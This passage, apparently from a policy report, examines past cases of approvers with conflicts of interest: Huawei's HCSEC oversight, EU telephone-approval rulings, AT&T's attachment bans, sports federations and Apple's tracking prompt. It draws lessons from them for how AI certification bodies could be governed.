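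The government decided to keep the evaluation centre's staff at Huawei. Its review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argued that Huawei employees had better access to the company's equipment, code and engineers. Huawei also had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for outsiders. The government accepted the committee's fallback option of stronger oversight and a larger role for GCHQ in choosing senior staff.

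A new oversight board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and telephone operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Operators had to withdraw from discussions in which they had a commercial conflict of interest.

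| Safeguard | How it worked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of products | The NCSC had the final say, after consulting operators and the centre | A contractual matter limited that choice in practice in 2020 |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ led the selection | The people it chose still worked for Huawei |
| Security vetting | Staff needed the clearance required of intelligence officers | Few people had both the skills and the clearance |
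| Access to products | Huawei had 30 days to supply source code and 12 weeks to supply hardware | Six of nine hardware deliveries were late in 2020 |
| Independence audit | Ernst & Young checked budgets, hiring, planning and reporting each year, at the government's expense | The audit did not cover technical quality or whether the overall arrangement was suitable |
| Reporting | Results went directly to the NCSC and operators, and the board reported annually | Publication depended on the government |

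### Why the centre could be so critical

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) is a harsh assessment of Huawei's products from a laboratory that Huawei owned. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The board concluded that it could provide "only limited assurance" about managing the long-term risks, and that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier.

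The centre examined two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of four different releases of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The newer one had only six copies of two releases, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which made bad code harder to find.

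The NCSC did not think these defects came from Chinese state interference, so the board could criticise Huawei's engineering severely without blaming the Chinese state. The board, which included Huawei executives, approved its annual reports unanimously, and the company accepted the criticism of its processes. This makes it less likely that the government exaggerated the findings for political reasons.

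Boeing's delegates and HCSEC's engineers both worked for the manufacturer and had inside access. The most important safeguard was probably that HCSEC reported its findings directly to the NCSC and the operators that used the equipment, whereas Boeing's delegates might raise a concern only with colleagues. The NCSC assessed the technical risk, the board set the level of assurance, and the operators had to manage the remaining risk, so HCSEC did not decide whether its own findings were acceptable.

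The government's role in appointments also mattered. A director who got the job through GCHQ, and who may want to work in British security again, has a career reason to be honest, which a Boeing delegate lacked. The audits were useful but mattered less. Ernst & Young found no major concerns about independence in the 2018 audit, but Huawei's deputy chair had a say in choosing the auditor, and the same firm did all of the first seven audits, starting in 2014. Research reviewed by Short and Toffel suggests that such long relationships can make auditors lenient.

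Huawei accepted all this because it wanted to sell equipment. Britain was a prominent customer, and the company hoped its openness there would reassure other governments. A small country that depends on one national operator would have much less bargaining power. The British model also doesn't test whether a certifier would treat its competitors fairly, because HCSEC assessed only Huawei's products and could not delay a rival's.

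### What the centre could not fix

HCSEC could find problems in Huawei's code but couldn't make the company write better code. In 2016 it described many problems in how Huawei managed its software. Huawei rejected the findings, and the same problems remained in 2018. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board regarded this as an initial budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified.

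The centre also struggled to confirm that it was testing the right software. Engineers write source code, which a computer converts into the program that runs on the equipment. HCSEC tried to rebuild the program from the source code and check that it matched the one in British networks. Huawei's process for building its software was so disorderly that in 2018 the centre couldn't do this at any useful scale. The same doubt about whether the tested version is the one in use applies to AI products that run on a supplier's own servers.

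Later results were mixed. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei supplied eight product builds in 2020 that passed the matching test, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities HCSEC had reported. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life. But the Oversight Board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software and security engineering that year, so outside pressure had done more to fix individual faults than to improve the practices that produced them.

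In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a change in US trade rules, which the NCSC feared would make some products too hard to assess. The order is therefore not evidence that HCSEC had been too lenient or that its criticism led to Huawei's removal. Changes in a product's supply chain can leave a laboratory unable to vouch for it, and AI certifiers that depend on foreign chips or models could face the same difficulty.

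The public has seen no annual report since 2021. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided against publication, while the centre continued working in Banbury. The NCSC and the operators may still receive its findings, which matters most for security. But the government's decision means outsiders can no longer check whether the centre is as critical of Huawei as it was.

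## Court and regulator rulings on network operators that approve rivals' products

A court can reject a dual role before anyone proves that it did harm, as the European Court of Justice did in 1991 with Belgium's state telephone operator, the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT). RTT ran the country's only public telephone network, sold telephones, and decided which of its competitors' telephones people could connect. This is the closest precedent for an AI certifier that is also a deployer, because RTT depended on the network and controlled whether rivals could reach the customers it sold to. But rulings show what judges think the law should tolerate, and they seldom measure how the approver behaved.

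### Cheap telephones in Belgian shops

The dispute began when the retailer GB-Inno-BM sold cheap telephones from outside the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. RTT had not approved the phones, and the shops didn't tell customers that connecting them was therefore illegal. RTT sued over the missing warning. GB-Inno-BM replied that the approval rules themselves broke Community law, because RTT was approving products that competed with its own. The Brussels commercial court referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

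An advocate general advises that court publicly before it rules. Darmon (1989) explained in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* that RTT had a monopoly on each subscriber's first telephone and faced competition only for second ones. RTT wrote the technical specifications and decided which telephones met them. Belgian rules required approval only for equipment that RTT had not supplied, so its own telephones were exempt.

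Darmon thought Belgium could leave this power with RTT. A bad telephone could harm the network, its users or maintenance staff, and national networks still differed technically, so he considered the network's operator a reasonable choice to set and apply the test. The specifications, procedure and fees were the same for Belgian and imported telephones. If those rules were acceptable, he argued, they did not become a barrier to imports merely because a seller of telephones applied them.

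His one condition was that an importer RTT turned down had to be able to go to court, and the court had to be able to examine the technical reasons, with the help of experts if necessary. Most member states had arrangements like Belgium's and already allowed such a review. The apparent exceptions were Italy, Ireland and Luxembourg.

On competition law, Darmon relied on the difference between holding a dominant position, which is legal, and abusing it. He accepted that abuse might be more likely when the approver also sold telephones, but he objected to treating a risk of abuse as abuse, because that would rest on a presumption instead of proven conduct.

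In the earlier cases he cited, the Court had looked at how authorities and companies used their power to approve products. The French postal authorities had broken the law by repeatedly refusing, without good reason, to approve British franking machines. Carmakers with the exclusive right to certify vehicles of their own brand could break the law by charging excessive fees.

### The 1991 judgment

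In *RTT v GB-Inno-BM*, the Court agreed with Darmon that sellers must be able to challenge refusals in court, but it rejected his view of competition law. It reasoned that a company with a monopoly in one market abuses its position if it reserves a neighbouring market for itself without an objective need. RTT had a monopoly on the network, and telephones were the neighbouring market. RTT could in effect choose which competing telephones reached customers, because it wrote the specifications and granted approvals.

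A state that gave an operator this power therefore broke the Treaty, and GB-Inno-BM did not have to prove that RTT had ever refused a sound telephone. The Court accepted that the network needed protection, but an independent body could provide it by checking telephones against published specifications. The European Court of Justice later repeated in *Procureur du Roi v Jean-Marie Lagauche and others* (1993) that fair competition requires "equality of opportunity" between companies.

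Darmon's concern about proof was reasonable, since nobody had shown that RTT treated its rivals badly. But his remedy works best against an outright refusal, as in the franking machine case, and less well against delay or a specification that happens to suit the operator's own supplier. The Court's rule avoids these problems of proof, although it also bars operators that would have used the power fairly.

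### Why a separate directorate was not enough

Article 6 of *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988) had already required member states to have an independent body for telephone approvals from 1 July 1989. This body would write the specifications, monitor their application and grant approvals. The European Commission explained that a competitor could not do the monitoring "in view of the obvious conflict of interest". France challenged the directive, but the Court upheld Article 6 in March 1991.

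The body had to be independent of any company offering telecommunications goods or services, which excluded even a network operator that sold no telephones. The rule covered conflicts of interest from using the products as well as from competing with their makers, as Article 31(4) of the EU AI Act now does.

In May 1989, France moved equipment approvals from the directorate that ran the telephone network to a new directorate in the same ministry. The following April, Annick Neny sold fax machines without approval, and prosecutors charged her. In *Criminal proceedings against Annick Neny, née Taillandier* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that different directorates of a single authority "cannot be regarded as independent of each other". The directive therefore ruled out penalties for selling equipment without such an authority's approval.

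The Court dealt with this point in one sentence. It did not examine staffing or information barriers, or ask whether the new directorate had favoured the old one. The ruling therefore defines independence in law but isn't evidence that internal separation fails in practice. Such a blunt rule has a practical justification, because a court can read an organisation chart much more easily than it can check whether two offices share a minister's priorities. SDAIA's regulatory and operational units, which answer to one board, would fail the same test if it applied to them.

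Independent testing doesn't solve the problem either if the operator still writes the criteria. In a related French case, *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (1992) points out that the telecommunications administration would still have set the specifications even if a wholly unconnected body had checked the equipment.

*Lagauche*, which the Court decided on the same day as Taillandier's case, involved the opposite arrangement. The Belgian minister set the requirements for cordless telephones and other radio equipment, and RTT only checked whether products met them. The Treaty's competition rules allowed this, but Article 6 prohibited it for equipment that the directive covered. Darmon had noted that the minister responsible for telephones also managed RTT, so the two roles were less separate than they appeared, but the Court did not discuss that link.

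| Who wrote the criteria | Who checked the products | Treaty competition rules | Article 6 of the 1988 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTT | RTT | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The minister | RTT | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A directorate of the ministry that ran the network | The same directorate | Not decided in Taillandier's case | Not allowed |
| The telecoms administration | An unconnected body | – | Not allowed, in Tesauro's opinion |

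Under the Treaty rules, the power to write the criteria mattered more than the power to test. Mauritius Telecom shares the power to write criteria but has no power to test, although European telephone law does not bind it.

*Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008), the current law, still refers to an "obvious conflict of interest", but its Article 6 requires independence only for monitoring the specifications. By then much less equipment needed approval, because a 1999 directive had let manufacturers declare for themselves that most telephone equipment met the rules. EU telecoms law also requires a state that owns or controls an operator to keep regulation structurally separate from that ownership.

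Self-declaration is less risky for a telephone than for most AI, because a laboratory can test whether a telephone sends too much voltage down the line.

### Britain's independent board

Britain took equipment approval away from its network operator without a court ruling. In late 1980 the industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, told Parliament that a self-financing independent body would approve equipment for connection to the network. According to Hansard's *British Telecommunications Bill*, the British Standards Institution, which didn't run the network, would draft the standards and the minister would approve them.

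Industry had some influence over the British Approvals Board for Telecommunications (BABT). Hansard (1982) lists ten organisations that could nominate board members, including British Telecom and several manufacturers' associations. British Telecom and two of those associations also agreed to provide half of a start-up loan of up to £200,000. But British Telecom was only one of the ten nominating organisations, and the manufacturers had an interest in gaining approval for equipment that would compete with British Telecom's.

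Before BABT was ready, the government arranged interim approvals with British Telecom. The first telephones released for private sale were seven models from GEC, Plessey, STC and Thorn-Ericsson (Hansard, 1982). British Telecom had already approved these models, and it supplied most of the telephones in this first category itself. Its existing suppliers therefore got a head start on other manufacturers, even though the government was trying to open the market.

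BABT began accepting applications after the minister approved the first five standards in October 1982 (Hansard, 1982). By November 1983 it had received 52 applications for simple telephones and approved one. More than half of the applicants had withdrawn or not yet paid, and the other telephones were still being tested. The government also blamed the low number of approvals on the late standard and on foreign telephones that did not suit British networks. It had approved 34 new models under the interim schemes (Hansard, 1983).

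Slow approvals alone are weak evidence that a certifier has a conflict of interest from competing with applicants. BABT approved one telephone out of 52, although it had no telephones to sell. If British Telecom had done the same, its rivals would have suspected sabotage. Slow approvals may only mean that a new certifier has unfinished standards and unprepared applicants, which will probably be true of AI certifiers too.

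In April 1984 a minister said that the new system had transformed the choice of equipment, but that approvals took too long and kept products off the market. He let equipment that passed the safety tests get conditional interim approval at once and go through the remaining tests later (Hansard, 1984). He also expected a review to produce simpler compulsory standards, with optional ones for quality. Such standards would suit AI certification, because narrow compulsory criteria leave a certifier less room to favour anyone.

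British Telecom kept some approval powers under the 1981 law. The UK Parliament's *Telecommunications Act 1984* refers to approvals that the company had issued under that law. Britain therefore transferred these powers gradually, and the larger choice of telephones came from opening the market as well as from changing the approver.

### AT&T and the attachments

In the United States, AT&T ran most of the telephone network and owned Western Electric, which made its telephones. AT&T offered rivals no procedure for getting their products approved. Its terms of service, filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied.

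The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped on to a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the call. The cup had no electrical connection to the network, but the FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the cup made speech harder to understand. In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned the decision, noting that a caller could get the same effect with a cupped hand. It held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

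AT&T allowed the Hush-A-Phone but kept a broad ban on attaching other companies' devices. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which let people on two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the Carterfone, like the Hush-A-Phone, had no electrical connection to the network. In 1968 the FCC found that the device did not harm the network and struck down the ban. Telephone companies could still act against equipment that caused real harm.

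AT&T then allowed rival equipment, but only if customers also rented a protective device from the telephone company, which AT&T's own equipment did not need. This made competing products more expensive without refusing any of them, and an obstacle of that kind would have been hard to challenge through Darmon's right of appeal. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, sued over the requirement and won about $277 million after damages were automatically tripled under US antitrust law. An appeals court upheld the award in 1983.

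AT&T's concern had some basis. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but it also found that a properly enforced certification programme would be an acceptable alternative to AT&T's protective devices.

The FCC adopted a registration programme for telephone equipment in 1975. Manufacturers had their equipment tested against technical limits meant to prevent harm to the network, sent the results to the FCC and received a registration. Customers could then plug the equipment in without AT&T's permission. The telephone companies and state regulators fought the programme until 1977, when an appeals court upheld it and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

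People went on to connect millions of answering machines, fax machines and modems without the widespread damage that AT&T had warned of. This is the best evidence of outcomes in any of these disputes. It suggests that AT&T had greatly overstated the risk, whether out of self-interest or because its engineers were used to controlling everything on the network. The network may still have needed some protection, since the registration rules screened out some harmful equipment.

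The FCC later gave up most of this work as well. Since 2001, either private certification bodies have approved telephone equipment or its suppliers have declared it compliant, based on technical criteria that an industry council publishes. Europe and the United States both took approvals away from operators and, once the technical rules had settled, relied much more on self-certification.

### Sports federations and standards committees

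The European Court later applied the reasoning of the Belgian case to sport. In Greece, anyone who wanted to hold a motorcycle race needed the consent of ELPA, a motoring club. ELPA also organised races and signed sponsorship and advertising contracts for them. A rival non-profit association, MOTOE, applied for permission, did not get it and sued the Greek state.

In *Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v Elliniko Dimosio* (2008), the European Court of Justice again found that the arrangement gave the approver, ELPA, an obvious advantage over its competitors. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had acted unfairly, because a risk of abuse was enough. ELPA's non-profit status did not exempt it from competition law, which matters for AI because trade associations and hospital coalitions are often non-profits.

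In MOTOE's case, the Court objected that Greek law had given ELPA its approval power without restrictions, obligations or review. The Court did not set a general rule that an independent body must take over, so an approver that competes with applicants might keep its power if the law controls it tightly enough.

The Court developed this idea in a dispute over the European Super League, a football competition that twelve leading clubs announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required new competitions to get their approval first and threatened to punish clubs and players who took part in unapproved ones. Both also organise competitions and earn money from them. Their powers came from their own rules, not from any government.

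The European Court of Justice held that FIFA and UEFA's rules for approving interclub football competitions broke competition law, according to its summary of the judgment, *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023). No framework ensured that the rules were "transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate" (announcement quoted by the Irish sports website The 42, 2023). The Court did not rule that FIFA and UEFA had to approve the Super League.

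UEFA had already amended its approval rules in June 2022, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog. The case then went back to Madrid, where a commercial court ruled in May 2024 that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominant positions.

These rulings come closer to Darmon's view that safeguards can be enough, but they require the safeguards to exist before anyone applies. Sport may justify a less strict rule than telephones because someone has to coordinate fixtures, and the governing body is the obvious choice. An AI certifier has no comparable reason to compete with the companies it certifies.

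A US case offers an even closer parallel to an industry group that writes AI criteria. In the early 1970s Hydrolevel sold a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the boiler code, and an executive at Hydrolevel's main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the relevant committee. He helped draft both a question to the society and its answer, which implied that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

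In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it gained nothing from the scheme and its leaders had not approved it. The ruling gives an association like TM Forum a strong reason, at least in the United States, to control what members do in its name. The case also shows that a single letter interpreting the criteria can do as much damage as refusing a certificate.

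### Apple's tracking prompt

The most recent cases concern a rule Apple imposed on other companies' apps. Since April 2021, an iPhone or iPad app has had to show Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. Apple runs the system the apps depend on, decides which apps its store will carry, and sells advertising itself. Like RTT, it set a condition that competitors had to meet to reach customers, though it wasn't certifying anyone's privacy practices.

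The new rule may have helped Apple's own sales. LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million for Abusive Implementation* (2025) cites an October 2021 Financial Times article that reported a "windfall" for Apple's advertising business. Growth after the rule change doesn't prove that Apple designed the rule to increase its sales.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for how it implemented the prompt that asks users whether an app may track them, between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the prompt's aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law by itself, so other companies' apps also had to show their own consent request. Users therefore had to agree twice to be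 tracked, although refusing once was enough.

Apple had applied looser rules to itself. At first it did not ask users' permission to use their data for its own advertising in the App Store, and France's privacy regulator fined it €8 million for this. Later it asked once. According to TechRadar's *Apple fined over €150 million in France for discriminatory consent practices* (2025), the competition authority concluded that the double request required of other apps did the most harm to small publishers, which depend more on data from other companies than large platforms do.

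Loeve and Foo reported for Reuters that this was the first fine by any antitrust regulator over the prompt. Apple said it was disappointed and that the authority had not required any specific changes. Apple appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, but had yet to rule on the merits, according to the online tracker *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

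Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally, that they harmed the developers who depended on Apple, and that they went further than privacy required. The authority said Apple could have given users the same protection by letting developers obtain consent in a single step. Apple strongly disagreed and said it would appeal, arguing that the decision favoured advertising companies and data brokers over users' privacy.

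Some of the complainants did have an interest in weaker privacy protection, just as GB-Inno-BM had an interest in selling unapproved telephones. The authorities sensibly separated the rule's purpose from its design. The same approach would work for an AI criterion that required data to stay in the country. A regulator could accept the aim and still ask whether a less restrictive rule would achieve it, and whether the operator that wrote the criterion also had to meet it.

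The fines were probably too small to deter Apple. The French fine equaled less than four hours of the company's worldwide revenue. The French authority had refused to suspend the prompt before its launch in 2021 and did not impose the fine until four years later. An AI startup that a dominant certifier kept out of the market for four years would probably no longer exist to benefit from the ruling.

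### Leniency and market power

Under competition law, courts and regulators compare how an approver treats itself with how it treats its rivals, without judging whether its standard is high enough. An authority can therefore end unequal treatment by having the approver relax its rule for everyone. Apple warned in October 2025 that pressure from regulators might force it to withdraw the tracking prompt in Europe, which would have removed both the inequality and the privacy protection.

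In Belgium, GB-Inno-BM sold telephones and therefore had a reason to challenge RTT. If RTT had supplied unsafe telephones and also approved everyone else's unsafe telephones, competitors would have had little to complain about. Competitors would likewise have little reason to challenge a national operator that approves its own weak AI systems and is equally lenient with other suppliers. The operator's customers would be harmed, and they would have to rely on safety, consumer or liability law.

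The rules on abuse of dominance also apply only to organisations with substantial market power. RTT, AT&T, UEFA and Apple all controlled something that their rivals could not do without. One hospital laboratory among thirty would not have such control, nor would a cloud provider whose safety rating customers could ignore. EU competition authorities seldom find a company dominant if its market share is below 40%.

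A voluntary AI certificate could acquire that power if governments or large operators refused to buy anything without it. Until then, a rejected supplier would have to show something else, such as an agreement between competitors to keep it out. The law on such agreements doesn't require any one member to be dominant, so it is the more likely route against an industry group that writes criteria to suit its members. But the supplier would need evidence of what happened in the group's committee, and it probably would not have attended the meetings.
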